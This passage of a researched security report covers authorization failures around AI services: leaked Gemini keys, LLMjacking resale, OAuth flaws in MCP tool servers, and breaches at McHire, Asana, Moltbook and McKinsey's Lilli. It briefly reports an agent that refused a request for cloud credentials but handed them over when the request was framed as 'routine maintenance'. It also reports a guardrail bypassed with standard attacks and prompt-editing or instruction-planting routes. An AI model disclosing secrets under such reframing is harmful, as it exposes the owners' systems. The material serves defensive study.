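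*Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* describes how a harmless Google API key became sensitive because Gemini, Google's family of AI models, accepted keys of the same kind. Leon's research was for Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked keys.

1. A developer creates a key for a map and puts it on a public page. By default, the key works for every Google service enabled in the project.
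2. Perhaps years later, a colleague enables the Gemini API in the same project to try out an idea.
3. The key on the public page now works for Gemini as well, and Google doesn't notify anyone.

Anyone who copied the key from the page could run prompts at the owner's expense, use up the project's quota, and read documents the project had uploaded to Gemini, all without access to the company's own servers.

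Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 API keys that Gemini accepted. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google. One of Google's keys had been on a product's public page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed, and Truffle Security used it to get a list of models from Gemini. The count is probably low, because Common Crawl doesn't cover the whole web or any phone apps. The count also doesn't show how many of the keys belonged to projects with private files stored in Gemini.

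Google at first replied that the behaviour was intended. That view has some merit, because owners could restrict a key to particular services, and the page for creating keys warned users about unauthorised use. But a developer who followed the Maps instructions had no reason to treat the key as a secret, and the person who later enabled Gemini might not have known the key existed. Google reclassified the report as a bug in December 2025, after Truffle Security sent examples from Google's own sites.

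Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) reports that Google began blocking dormant keys on 7 May 2026 and that the Gemini API rejected keys with no restrictions from 19 June. Google scheduled all older keys to stop working in September. Their replacements, called auth keys, work only with Gemini by default. According to Tech Dev Notes' copy of Google's documentation (2026), each auth key belongs to a service account, an identity for a program, so administrators can control what that program may do. A thief can still copy an auth key, although Google promises to block leaked ones quickly.

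A key can therefore become a risk without being changed. A security review in 2023 could have correctly recorded the map key as public and harmless, but that record would have become wrong when somebody enabled Gemini. Annual reviews would leave the problem open for months, so checking every existing key in a project before enabling a new service there is safer. Leon suggests starting with the oldest keys, which developers are most likely to have published under the earlier advice.

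### How thieves use and resell model access

Sysdig, a cloud security company, first reported LLMjacking in May 2024. Later that year, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) estimated that an attack could cost a victim more than $100,000 a day. It found that buyers of stolen access included people banned by a model provider and people in sanctioned countries.

By 2026, investigators were seeing costs of that size in real cases. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on incidents in finance, retail, technology and transport investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. It found that charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day and reached $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the thieves' access (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*). In one case, attackers made more than 500,000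 calls in under eight hours, about 17 a second.

Some thieves use the stolen access for their own projects, and others sell it. Resellers combine many stolen keys behind a single address, a setup Google calls an "LLM Mixer". Red Canary's *Cloud Service Hijacking* explains that using several accounts keeps the service running if a provider disables one. The service looks much like an ordinary router to customers, but providers bill the victims for its usage.

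*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that one service reselling hijacked access charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models and left a single victim with almost $1 million in costs. At that price, it would take more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to cover the victim's costs.

Attackers can also use stolen keys to cover the AI costs of further attacks. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes research by the security company Bitsight into an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen keys and is sold on criminal forums.

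The Mandiant cases are the best evidence on costs, but they don't show what a typical theft costs, because companies tend to call in outside investigators only when the damage is serious. Truffle Security relays accounts from people who lost Gemini keys. A small business owner in Canada received a bill for $10,000, a developer on Reddit reported $82,000 in 48 hours, and another developer mentioned $1 million. These are the victims' own figures, and people with small bills have less reason to post about them.

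### What each remedy prevents

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope: limiting a key to named models or services | Use of a map key for Gemini, or of a cheap model's key for an expensive one | Any misuse within the limits |
| Expiry | Use of old leaks | Use before the expiry date |
| Rotation: issuing a new key and revoking the old one | Further use of copies already taken | A leak of the new key by the same route |
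| Spending limits | Very large bills | Theft of data, and loss of service once a thief has spent the allowance |
| Keeping keys on the server | Copying from web pages and apps | Leaks from repositories, logs and the server itself |
| Short-lived workload identities | Leaks of long-lived keys, because the program doesn't have one | Misuse by anyone who controls the program |

Narrow scope and a spending limit are usually the quickest protections to set up, but both have to cover the whole cloud account. In several of the Mandiant cases, the attackers switched on AI services that the victim had never used, so limits on the services already in use would not have applied. One attacker kept creating and deleting service accounts while watching the victim's billing page, which a separate limit for each service account would not have stopped. Google advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation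 of an AI service as a critical security incident.

Rotating a key protects its owner only if the old key stops working. LiteLLM's case shows that removing a leaked file does not affect copies already made. Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* recommends giving every credential an owning team and deciding in advance who may revoke it, so that nobody has to seek permission during an attack.

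A company can keep its API key hidden from visitors by having its web page or app send requests to the company's own server, which adds the key to each request and forwards it to the model. The server still needs to limit what it forwards, or strangers can use it to get free answers.

A workload identity replaces the stored key with proof of where a program is running. The cloud platform confirms that it started the program and gives it a temporary credential, which the platform renews as needed. Attackers who take over the program can still request new credentials while they control it. Wiz obtained temporary cloud credentials this way on a small number of the exposed tool servers. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes attackers who went from a developer's machine to full control of a cloud account in under 72 hours by abusing the cloud platform's trust in identities issued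 by a build service.

Static keys remain common because they take a minute to set up and much longer to replace. A developer pastes the key into a settings file, and it works on a laptop, a rented server or a partner's system. Before revoking it, somebody has to find every program that uses it, and any program they miss will stop working. Workload identities require an administrator to set up trust between the cloud platform and each place where the program runs, and a laptop may have no platform that can confirm its identity. Even exchanging one kind of key for another can go wrong. In *Account only issues AQ. prefix keys*, a post on Google's developer forum, a paying Gemini customer reported that Google would issue only the new auth keys to the account and that the Gemini API rejected every one of them, and asked for the old kind back.

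## OAuth between AI agents and tool servers

OAuth lets a user connect an AI assistant to their account at another company without giving it a permanent key. But Zhou and colleagues found that many tool servers have flaws in their OAuth login, and that some of these flaws let an attacker obtain the user's token.

### The login step by step

Suppose the insurer lets policyholders connect their own AI assistants to its tool server. A policyholder asks the assistant on their laptop about a claim, and this assistant has never contacted the insurer before.

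In OAuth, the assistant is the client, and the tool server is the resource server, which holds the data and checks tokens. The authorization server logs the user in and issues the tokens, and a different company may run it. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) compares the authorization server to a passport office and the tool server to a bouncer, who checks passports but doesn't issue them.

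Under MCP's July 2026 revision, the login goes as follows:

1. Discovery: the assistant sends a request without a token. The tool server rejects it with code 401 and points to a document that names its authorization server. The assistant then fetches the authorization server's own document, which lists the addresses for logging in and for obtaining tokens.
2. Client registration: the assistant obtains or presents a client ID, which tells the authorization server which program is asking.
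3. User consent: the assistant opens the login page in the policyholder's browser. The policyholder logs in and sees a consent page with the assistant's name and the permissions it wants.
4. Authorization code: if the policyholder approves, the authorization server sends the browser to the assistant's redirect address with a short code attached. For a program on a laptop, this address usually begins with "localhost", which means the same machine.
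5. Token exchange: the assistant sends the code directly to the authorization server and receives an access token.
6. Tool call: the assistant repeats its original request with the token. The tool server checks the token and looks up the claim.

The assistant should request only the permissions it needs. If the policyholder later asks it to submit a new claim, the tool server can return a 403 error naming the missing permission, and the assistant can send the policyholder back to the consent page. Dissanayaka points out that a user consents once, but the agent may then make hundreds of calls in ways the user never pictured. A valid token is evidence that the user granted access, but not that they wanted a particular call.

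During discovery, the assistant fetches addresses supplied by a server it has no reason to trust yet. A malicious tool server could use this to make an assistant running in the cloud send requests to private addresses, an attack called server-side request forgery. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises clients to block such requests. It also requires them to reject login links that don't begin with http or https, since some other kinds of link run code instead of opening a page.

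### PKCE

The authorization code travels through the browser, where an attacker might copy it, for example by using a malicious app on the same device to intercept the redirect. *Proof Key for Code Exchange by OAuth Public Clients* (Sakimura, Bradley and Agarwal, 2015) describes PKCE, a defence that makes a stolen code useless without a second secret.

Before opening the browser, the client makes up a random string called the code verifier. It should be between 43 and 128 characters long, according to *Generating the code challenge for PKCE in OAuth 2*. The client then computes a code challenge from it:

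`code_challenge = BASE64URL(SHA256(ASCII(code_verifier)))`

ASCII converts the characters to bytes. SHA-256, a hash function, turns the bytes into a 256-bit fingerprint. Computing the fingerprint is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover a long random string from it. BASE64URL encodes the fingerprint in characters that are safe in a web address.

The client puts the challenge in the login link and keeps the verifier secret. The authorization server stores the challenge with the code it issues. To get a token, the client sends the code and the verifier. The authorization server then hashes the verifier and compares the result with the stored challenge. A thief who copied the code and the challenge still can't supply the verifier, so the exchange fails.

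PKCE also has a "plain" method, in which the challenge is the verifier itself, so anyone who can read the login link has everything needed to use the code. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to use the hashed method whenever they are technically able to.

PKCE ties the authorization code to whoever started the login. This protects the policyholder if their own assistant started the login, but not if an attacker started it and tricked the policyholder into finishing it, because the attacker then has the verifier.

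### Redirect addresses, state and audience

The main defence against a login started by an attacker is for the authorization server to send codes only to redirect addresses that the client registered in advance. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, from the IETF, which maintains the OAuth standards, requires the redirect address in a request to match a registered one exactly. The one exception is the port number in localhost addresses, because an app on a laptop may have to use a different port each time.

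The client must also check that a code belongs to the login it started. It puts a random value called the state in the login link, and the authorization server returns that value with the code. If the returned value doesn't match, the client should discard the code. Without this check, an attacker could log in to their own account, keep the code, and get the policyholder's browser to deliver it to the policyholder's assistant. The assistant would then work in the attacker's account, where the attacker could read any document the policyholder uploaded.

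An assistant connected to many tool servers deals with many authorization servers, and one of them may be malicious. In a mix-up attack, the malicious server tricks the assistant into sending it an authorization code that an honest server issued. Since July 2026, MCP has recommended that authorization servers identify themselves in each reply. The client must compare this identifier, character by character, with the one it recorded before the login. The client must also reject a reply without an identifier if the authorization server has advertised that it includes one.

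The last check limits where a token is valid. The client names the intended tool server in both the login link and the token exchange, and the authorization server writes that name into the token as its audience. A tool server must reject any token issued for a different audience. Otherwise, if the insurer and a weather service trusted the same authorization server, a dishonest weather service could take the tokens that assistants sent it and use them to read insurance claims. This protection depends on the authorization server supporting audiences, but MCP requires clients to name the tool server either way.

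For the same reason, MCP forbids a tool server from forwarding a client's token to another service. If the insurer's tool server needs data from another service, it has to obtain a separate token.

### Clients that nobody knows in advance

OAuth was widely used long before MCP, usually between companies with a prior arrangement. A developer registered an app with a service, received a client secret and kept it on a server. The secret proved the app's identity during the token exchange.

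An assistant on a laptop can't keep a client secret, just as a phone app can't hide an API key. All 119 servers in Zhou and colleagues' main test had clients running in similar environments. Without a client secret, the login's security depends much more on PKCE, strict redirect addresses and an informative consent page.

The assistant and the tool server have often had no earlier contact. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) describes three ways for a client to get an ID. The traditional one is pre-registration. Another is dynamic client registration, in which the client sends its name and redirect addresses to a registration endpoint and automatically receives an ID. This is convenient, but an attacker can register the same way under the name of a well-known assistant.

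MCP's preferred way to identify clients is now the client ID metadata document. The client's ID is a web address, and the document at that address lists the client's name and redirect addresses. The authorization server fetches the document and checks that it lists the redirect address in the login link. An attacker can't add an address to a document on the real developer's website but can publish a document on their own website, so the authorization server still has to decide which websites to trust. Fetching documents from addresses that strangers supply also exposes the authorization server to server-side request forgery.

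Localhost redirect addresses also let an attacker impersonate a genuine assistant. The attacker's program, running on the policyholder's laptop, can present the web address of the genuine assistant's document and wait for the code on the same laptop. The consent page then displays the genuine assistant's name. Model Context Protocol requires the page to display the host name of the redirect address, but that is "localhost" for both the real assistant and the impostor. The protocol also recommends an extra warning for clients that use only localhost addresses, and permits additional proof of the client's identity.

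### The second login and the confused deputy

Zhou and colleagues found that 81 of the 119 servers connect to another company's service on the user's behalf. Suppose the insurer's tool server can fetch photos of the damage from a policyholder's cloud storage account. It also needs the policyholder's permission to access that account, so it starts a second OAuth login in which the tool server is the client. It keeps the resulting storage token and uses it whenever the assistant requests photos.

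The second login can turn the tool server into a confused deputy without any hostile text reaching the model. According to *Security Best Practices*, the attack is possible if four conditions hold:

- The tool server uses one fixed client ID at the storage company, whichever assistant is asking.
- Assistants can register themselves with the tool server.
- The storage company sets a browser cookie to remember that the user has consented.
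- The tool server doesn't ask for the user's consent to each new assistant before it contacts the storage company.

The policyholder first connects a genuine assistant, which leaves the storage company's consent cookie in their browser. The attacker then registers a new client with the tool server, using a redirect address they control, and sends the policyholder a link that starts a login for this client. When the policyholder clicks it, the tool server sends the browser to the storage company under the usual client ID. The storage company finds the cookie and skips its consent page. The login returns to the tool server, which issues a code for the new client and sends it to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can fetch the policyholder's photos.

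The storage company recognised the right user and the right tool server, but it had no information about the new client behind the request. PKCE wouldn't have helped, because the attacker started the login.

The tool server can prevent this by showing its own consent page for each new client before it contacts the storage company. MCP requires this page to name the client, list the permissions and display the redirect address. The tool server must not set the cookie that holds the state value until the user approves, because otherwise an attacker could craft a link that bypasses the page.

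### Flaws in 119 real servers

Zhou and colleagues tested how well real servers carry out these checks. Of the 2,428 servers with OAuth, they considered only the 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration, because registering by hand with the others would have taken too long. They removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that turned out not to require authentication, and 7 that returned a reply without any action by the user. They couldn't test another 573 because 316 had strict company access controls, 207 failed to connect or run properly, and 50 didn't support dynamic registration after all. This left 119 servers to test.

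The researchers connected to each server with the Copilot assistant in VS Code, a code editor, and recorded the traffic with Burp Suite, a program for inspecting web requests. Their detection software first reassembled each login from the recorded requests. It used the state value to match a login link to its reply, and the authorization code to match the reply to the token exchange. It also used the redirect address to distinguish the assistant's login, which redirected to the user's machine, from any second login, which redirected to the tool server.

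The software then checked the recorded traffic for missing protections and sent altered requests to see whether the server would accept them. For example, it removed the PKCE challenge, substituted a different redirect address or sent a code the client had already used. Testers inspected the consent pages by hand. They used their own accounts and did not take over anyone else's.

The software raised 379 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 325 by hand. Most of the 54 false alarms occurred because the software stopped following a login after five redirects and missed a later check. The researchers also found one flaw that the software had missed, but they had no complete list of flaws to compare against, so there may be others.

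| Flaw | What goes wrong | Servers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious registration | Anyone can register a client with any redirect address | 114 (95.8%) |
| Blind client trust | The server accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 (10.1%) |
| Layer inconsistency | The first login uses PKCE but the second doesn't | 12 (10.1%) |
| Nested context pollution | An attacker can change a redirect address stored in the second login's state value | 7 (5.9%) |
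| PKCE downgrade | The server accepts a login with no challenge or with the plain method | 81 (68.1%) |
| Consent page bypass | The user can approve without seeing the redirect address | 72 (60.5%) |
| Open redirect | The server accepts a redirect address other than the registered one | 28 (23.5%) |
| Weak state | The state value is missing or predictable | 3 (2.5%) |
| Code replay | A code works more than once | 6 (5.0%) |

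Every server had at least one confirmed flaw. The counts for the nine types add up to 335, ten more than the study's total of 325, and the study doesn't explain the difference.

Malicious registration is so common partly because dynamic registration is meant to admit unknown assistants, so servers have to accept some redirect addresses they haven't seen before. An attacker who registers a malicious address must still persuade a user to open a link and approve the request. The flaw is most dangerous when the consent page doesn't display the redirect address, because the user then can't see that the code will go to an unfamiliar website. Even excluding the registration flaws, 102 of the 119 servers had a PKCE downgrade, a consent page bypass or both.

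Nested context pollution is rarer, but it can lead to account takeover through the second login. One affected server let AI tools manage database projects. In the second login, its state value contained the address to send the user to afterwards, with no protection against changes. An attacker could decode the state value, insert their own address and send the edited link to a victim. The login would then return to the tool server as usual, and the tool server would forward the victim's code to the attacker. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping the address on the tool server and putting only a random reference to it in the state value.

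The 119 servers are a poor sample of tool servers in general. They make up about 5% of the 2,428 servers with OAuth, and the researchers chose them from those that advertised dynamic registration. More than half of the 2,428 advertised no registration endpoint, so the 95.8% figure can't apply to all of them. The 316 servers with strict company access controls were probably better protected than average, so excluding them makes the results look worse. The search engines may also have missed servers behind firewalls and content delivery networks. But an outsider can start a login on any of the 119, so they are a reasonable sample of the servers an attacker would try first.

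Weak OAuth also occurs outside AI. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. PKCE downgrades worked against 43% of the providers that supported PKCE. The rate among the 119 tool servers is higher, though the two studies chose their samples differently.

### How two flaws led to an account takeover

One of the tested servers let AI tools create, read, change and delete documents in an online workspace. It had an open redirect and didn't insist on PKCE. The case has the catalogue number CVE-2025-69898, and the attack works like this:

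1. The attacker takes a login link for the server, replaces the redirect address with one on their own website and deletes the PKCE challenge.
2. The victim opens the link, logs in on the genuine login page and approves the request.
3. The authorization server doesn't compare the redirect address with the registered one, so it sends the code to the attacker's website.
4. The attacker submits the code. The authorization server has no stored challenge and therefore doesn't ask for a verifier. It issues a token for the victim's account.

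The attacker can now use the victim's documents through the tool server without knowing the victim's password. The victim may see only a login that didn't seem to finish.

An exact check of the redirect address would have stopped this attack, but requiring PKCE alone would have made little difference. Zhou and colleagues present the missing PKCE requirement as the flaw that makes a stolen code enough to get a token. PKCE would have blocked the exchange if the attacker had left the original challenge in the link, but an attacker who can edit the link can also replace the challenge with one made from their own verifier. PKCE is still worth requiring because it protects codes when an attacker intercepts a login they didn't start.

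The same reasoning applies to the 68.1% figure. A server that accepts logins without PKCE doesn't disable it for assistants that use it properly. The users most at risk are those whose assistants omit PKCE or use the plain method, and those whose login links an attacker can alter.

### When a server reuses one caller's login for another

A tool server can be unsafe even when login works correctly if it doesn't keep track of whose login it was. In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this problem caller identity confusion. The server obtains authorization through one caller and then uses it for requests from others.

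Researchers found tool servers for Slack and for Amazon's cloud billing data that log in once, at startup, with a powerful credential. The servers use that credential for every later tool call, no matter who sends the call, so anyone who can reach the Slack tool server can read and post messages through a legitimate account.

To find out how common the problem is, Huang and colleagues examined the source code of 6,137 tool-server projects. Their program, MCPAuthChecker, located each tool and traced what happens when somebody calls it. It looked for sensitive operations, such as running a command or reading a file, and checked whether the code authorized the current caller before performing them. If the effect of an authorization check was unclear, MCPAuthChecker ran the server and called the tool.

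The study reports insecure authorization in 2,846 projects, or 46.4%. This figure includes projects with no authorization at all, as well as those that reuse logins. The breakdown lists 1,279 projects with no authorization, 242 that store the result of one authorization and reuse it, and 1,639 whose checks during operation are partial or inconsistent. These add up to 3,160 insecure projects out of 5,714, which doesn't match the 2,846 reported. Going by the breakdown, about a third of projects have authorization but don't apply it reliably to each caller.

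Huang and colleagues studied code, not running services. Many tool servers run on one person's computer and serve only that person. Under MCP, servers that run as local processes should take their credentials from the computer's settings, so storing one login is normal there. This becomes a problem when other people or untrusted programs can also call the server. The study assumes an attacker who can do so, but doesn't measure how often that is possible. The 46.4% figure is best read as the proportion of projects that would be unsafe to share without changes.

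The researchers also examined 87 MCP-related projects with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity, and found 8 with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands remotely.

Even without protocol sessions, a tool server may need to keep data between calls, such as a half-completed claim form. It can give the assistant a handle, which is a reference that the assistant sends back with the next call. If the server accepts the handle from anyone, a stranger can open a policyholder's form by guessing its handle. *Security Best Practices* forbids servers from treating a handle as proof of identity. It recommends storing each form under the user ID from the verified token, so that the handle works only for the form's owner.

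### How MCP's authorization rules changed

Anthropic designed MCP mainly for tools on the user's own computer, and the first version did not require authentication for networked servers. The protocol has changed a great deal since.

| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authentication requirements for networked servers |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 and PKCE for logins over the web; dynamic registration recommended |
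| June 2025 | Tool servers identify their authorization server; tokens apply to a named tool server |
| November 2025 | Client ID metadata documents preferred; dynamic registration kept as a fallback |
| July 2026 | Clients check which authorization server replied; dynamic registration deprecated; protocol sessions removed |

Naming the tool server was introduced in June 2025 to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The July 2026 revision closed a related gap in registration. Clients must not reuse stored credentials from one authorization server at another, and must register again if a tool server changes its authorization server.

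WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, described the July revision as current in September 2026 and noted that most published guides did not yet reflect the end of dynamic registration. Authorization as a whole is still optional.

The March 2025 revision of MCP recommended that developers add dynamic registration, but sixteen months later MCP advised against it. Model Context Protocol (2026) keeps deprecated features for at least twelve months, so dynamic registration will remain in the protocol until at least July 2027, and existing servers may offer it for longer. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP development kits, which gives some idea of how much software may need updating.

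Zhou and colleagues studied servers before the July revision, so their results don't show how many have improved since. They suggest that developers often implemented only what a login needed to work and left out the security checks. Developers could easily do this by accident, because a login without PKCE or strict redirect addresses works normally for an honest user.

### What the specification can fix

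A specification can fix weaknesses that exist because two well-built programs have no agreed way to check something. An authorization server can't restrict a token to one tool server unless the client says which one it wants, and a client can't detect a mix-up attack unless the authorization server identifies itself. MCP has now added ways to provide both pieces of information. Client ID metadata documents also give unknown clients an identity that is harder to fake than a name typed into a registration form.

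Companies can also leave fewer decisions to users. Model Context Protocol now has a stable extension that lets an organisation grant access to tool servers through its own login system. When employees first log in, the approved servers are already connected, so they don't need a separate OAuth login for each one.

Most of the nine flaws occur because software skips checks that the OAuth rules already described. For example, authorization servers should already have matched redirect addresses exactly and rejected used codes. Zhou and colleagues want MCP to require limits on redirect addresses in dynamic registration. Stronger wording like this may help with the remaining flaws, but it won't correct software whose developers didn't follow the existing rules.

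Rules for clients can't ensure that an authorization server enforces PKCE. MCP requires a client to stop the login if the server doesn't advertise support for PKCE, but a server can advertise support and still accept logins that omit the challenge. A compliant client can't detect this because it always sends a challenge. Only the people who run the authorization server can fix this, by rejecting every login without a hashed challenge.

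Caller identity confusion also depends on developers, because MCP lets them decide how each server stores and reuses authorization. Huang and colleagues therefore say it isn't a flaw in the specification. Even after a correct OAuth login, a tool server has to check the current caller before every sensitive operation.

Responsibility for impersonation on localhost is harder to assign to either side. A developer can follow all the mandatory rules and still show the user a consent page that looks the same for a genuine assistant and a malicious program on the same laptop. The specification's extra proof of identity could prevent the impersonation, but it is optional, and the assistant would have to provide it without relying on a secret that other programs could copy.

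## Whose data an authenticated request returns

A correct login identifies the caller, but the AI interface must still check whether that caller may see each record it returns. As with PKCE, software without this check works normally for honest users, so developers can easily leave it out.

### A changed record number

Suppose a policyholder logs in to an insurer's website and opens claim 48213. The browser sends that number to the server along with a session token, and the server returns the claim. The policyholder then repeats the request with the number 48214, another customer's claim. The session is still valid, so a server that checks only the session returns the other customer's claim.

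The missing check is object-level authorization, which means deciding whether this caller may do this to this particular record. Security researchers call the flaw an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. In a database query, the fix can be a single extra condition:

```
SELECT * FROM claims WHERE claim_id = 48214

SELECT * FROM claims WHERE claim_id = 48214
  AND policyholder_id = [the user ID stored with the session]
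```

The first query returns the claim to anyone who is logged in, and the second returns it only to its owner. The user ID has to come from the session, because an attacker can change a user ID in the request as easily as a claim number.

In 2025, McHire, a recruitment site used by most McDonald's franchisees, returned applicants' records without checking whether the logged-in user was allowed to see them. Applicants on the site chat with Olivia, a bot made by Paradox.ai. ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?* describes how the researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry found a login page for Paradox staff and entered "123456" as both username and password, which made them administrators of a test restaurant. They applied for a job there and saw that the request that loaded their application contained a record number of about 64,185,742. When they lowered the number, the server returned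 a real applicant's name and contact details, along with a token for logging in as that applicant.

McHire exposed applicants' data because it did not check whether an account was allowed to see the records it requested. Krebs on Security (2025) attributes the exposure to the weak password, but that password only opened a test restaurant staffed by Paradox employees. Carroll and Curry point out that anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have retrieved the same data, so a stronger password would still have left it open to restaurant managers across the country.

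Paradox disabled the password within two hours of the report on 30 June 2025 and confirmed the next day that it had fixed both problems. Paradox's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) admits that nobody had logged in to the test account since 2019 and that earlier penetration tests had missed the flaw. Paradox also added an address for reporting security flaws, because the researchers had found none and had to email people at random. McDonald's called the flaw "unacceptable" and blamed its supplier, according to AI Magazine (2025).

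Long random record numbers would have made guessing much harder. They don't replace checking whether the user is allowed to see a record, because record numbers also appear in links, logs and replies to other requests.

### Keeping customers apart

Tenant separation applies the same check to whole companies. If several insurers shared one claims system, the server would have to take the caller's company from the verified login and use it to restrict every query, stored reply and search index. If the server saved the answer to "Which claims are overdue?" under the question alone, it could give one insurer's answer to another.

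Asana, which makes project-management software, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that AI assistants could search and update customers' projects. On 4 June it found a bug that could make the server return one company's information to properly logged-in users at another. No attacker was involved. Nudge Security reports that the bug affected about 1,000 customers, and lists task details, comments and uploaded files among the data potentially exposed.

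In a notice to customers quoted by UpGuard (2025), Asana blamed a bug in its code but didn't identify the check that failed. SANS's *NewsBites* describes it as a logic flaw. Asana kept the server offline until 17 June and reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of the company's status messages, shows that Asana announced "maintenance" on 5 June and first mentioned a bug on 16 June, the day it notified customers.

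Asana also asked customers to review what they had received through the server and delete anything that belonged to another organisation. This could be difficult, because an assistant may combine several records into one summary without naming the organisation each came from. Asana offered logs to help customers check.

A login can also distract from poor separation between customers' data. IntelFusions' *Logistics platform left fleet data and passwords exposed* (2026) describes an unnamed AI-powered service with an endpoint that returned several companies' fleet and shipment data to anyone who requested it. Requiring a login would have kept strangers out, but without other changes, each customer could still have read the other companies' data.

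### Assistants with wider rights than their users

The insurer's claims assistant serves every policyholder, so its database account can probably read every claim. If the developers let the model write its own database queries, the easiest way to protect other customers is to instruct the model in the system prompt to discuss only the current user's claims.

That sentence is a weak control. The model can misinterpret it, for instance when a policyholder whose relative has a separate policy asks about "our" claims. A user can keep rephrasing a question until the model answers, and a letter in the file can contain contrary instructions. Other people's records may already be in the model's input when it starts to answer. An agent failed in this way when it refused Wiz's direct request for cloud credentials, then returned them for "routine maintenance".

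Putting a second model or filter in front of the assistant helps only a little. In an exercise described by Milliman, a consultancy, testers bypassed a guardrail that classified each request by topic. They succeeded with nearly every type of attack on a standard list from OWASP, a software-security foundation.

Permissions work better at retrieval, where ordinary code decides which records the model receives. The insurer could replace free-form queries with a lookup function that takes the policyholder's ID from the session and doesn't let the model change it. If the model has to write queries, the database can enforce row-level security, which limits the rows each caller can read or change. A query for every claim would then return only the policyholder's own claims.

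Document search also needs to respect the user's permissions. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software divides documents into passages, finds those relevant to a question and gives them to the model. Each passage should keep the permissions of its original document, and the search should select only from passages the user is allowed to read. When an employee loses access to a document, the system also has to update the permissions on its passages.

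A model can't reveal a record it never received, but the retrieval checks that keep records from it can only enforce existing permissions. If a company has left its salary spreadsheet readable by all staff, an assistant can return it to any employee who asks about pay.

### Moltbook's missing row rules

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, launched in early 2026. Its founder said AI had written all the code. The site stored its data with Supabase, a hosted database service that web pages can query directly. A page that does this contains a key. The key is safe to publish if row-level security is on, because it then only identifies the project, but Moltbook hadn't set up row-level security.

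Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that anyone could use the key in Moltbook's public page to read and change the whole production database without logging in. The database accepted the key as valid, but every visitor had the same one, so it didn't show whether a request came from an agent's owner or a stranger.

The database held the login tokens of all the registered agents, which would have let an attacker post as any of them. It also held private messages between agents, some of which contained working credentials for other services, including OpenAI API keys. Write access was arguably worse, because an attacker could have used it to put instructions in front of thousands of agents that read the site. Wiz used this access to change the text of existing posts.

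Moltbook closed the hole in four rounds over about three hours on the night of 31 January. The first fix protected the tables that held agents' tokens and owners' details, and the second protected private messages and some other tables. Wiz then found that it could still edit posts. After Moltbook blocked that, Wiz found more unprotected tables, one of which held 29,631 email addresses. Moltbook would have avoided this search by denying access to every table first, then opening the few the site needed. Wiz's timeline doesn't include replacing the exposed tokens.

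### McKinsey's Lilli

Lilli is an AI assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its more than 43,000 employees. In February 2026, the security company CodeWall directed an autonomous AI agent to test Lilli but gave the agent no login.

CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that its agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which required no authentication. One of the 22 stored users' searches. It handled the text of a search safely but copied the names of the data fields into a database command, so an outsider could put their own commands in the field names, an old type of attack called SQL injection. CodeWall says the agent had read and write access to the whole production database within two hours. The agent combined the injection with an object-level flaw to read individual employees' search histories.

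Authentication on that endpoint would have stopped the agent, at least until it obtained a login. Narrower database permissions would have helped even without authentication. Saving a search only requires permission to add a row to one table, but the injected commands could reach every user's conversations.

The same database held Lilli's system prompts, so an attacker could have rewritten the assistant's instructions with one command. This is another reason not to rely on prompts for access control, because an intruder who can edit the prompts doesn't need a jailbreak to get around their rules. CodeWall says such a change would leave no log trail, but that depends on the database's settings, since databases can record changes to a table.

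CodeWall reported the flaws on 1 March. The next day McKinsey closed the open endpoints, removed the public documentation and took its development environment offline. CodeWall's founder told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the problem for more than two years. He also said that McKinsey's published disclosure policy amounted to permission for the test, and that McKinsey staff amended CodeWall's article before publication.

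### Records within reach and records taken

Reports about these cases often count every record an attacker could have reached as taken, but there is evidence of actual access to far fewer.

| Case | Records within reach | Records known to have been viewed or changed |
|---|---|---|
| McHire | Chat records numbered up to about 64 million | Seven viewed, five with personal details |
| Asana | Data from about 1,000 customers | None confirmed |
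| Moltbook | About 4.75 million records, including 1.5 million agent tokens and 4,060 private conversations | Samples viewed and posts edited by Wiz |
| Lilli | By CodeWall's count, 46.5 million messages, 57,000 accounts and 728,000 files | Some employees' identifiers and search histories, viewed by CodeWall's agent |

ian.sh refers to the personal data of more than 64 million applicants, a figure that matches the record number on the researchers' own application. That number suggests how many chats the system had recorded, but one person may have started several. Paradox adds that most of the records contained no personal information. It has an interest in a small number, though it concedes that the researchers briefly had access to the system containing all the chats.

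CodeWall's figures for Lilli probably include a lot of data that its agent never downloaded. An intruder can count the rows in a database table without reading them, and CodeWall says it limited its access to what it needed to confirm the flaws. Milliman nevertheless describes the agent as "pulling out" all 46.5 million messages. CodeWall also says that the database revealed file names and download addresses, but ig.technology reports that McKinsey says the files themselves were stored separately and never at risk.

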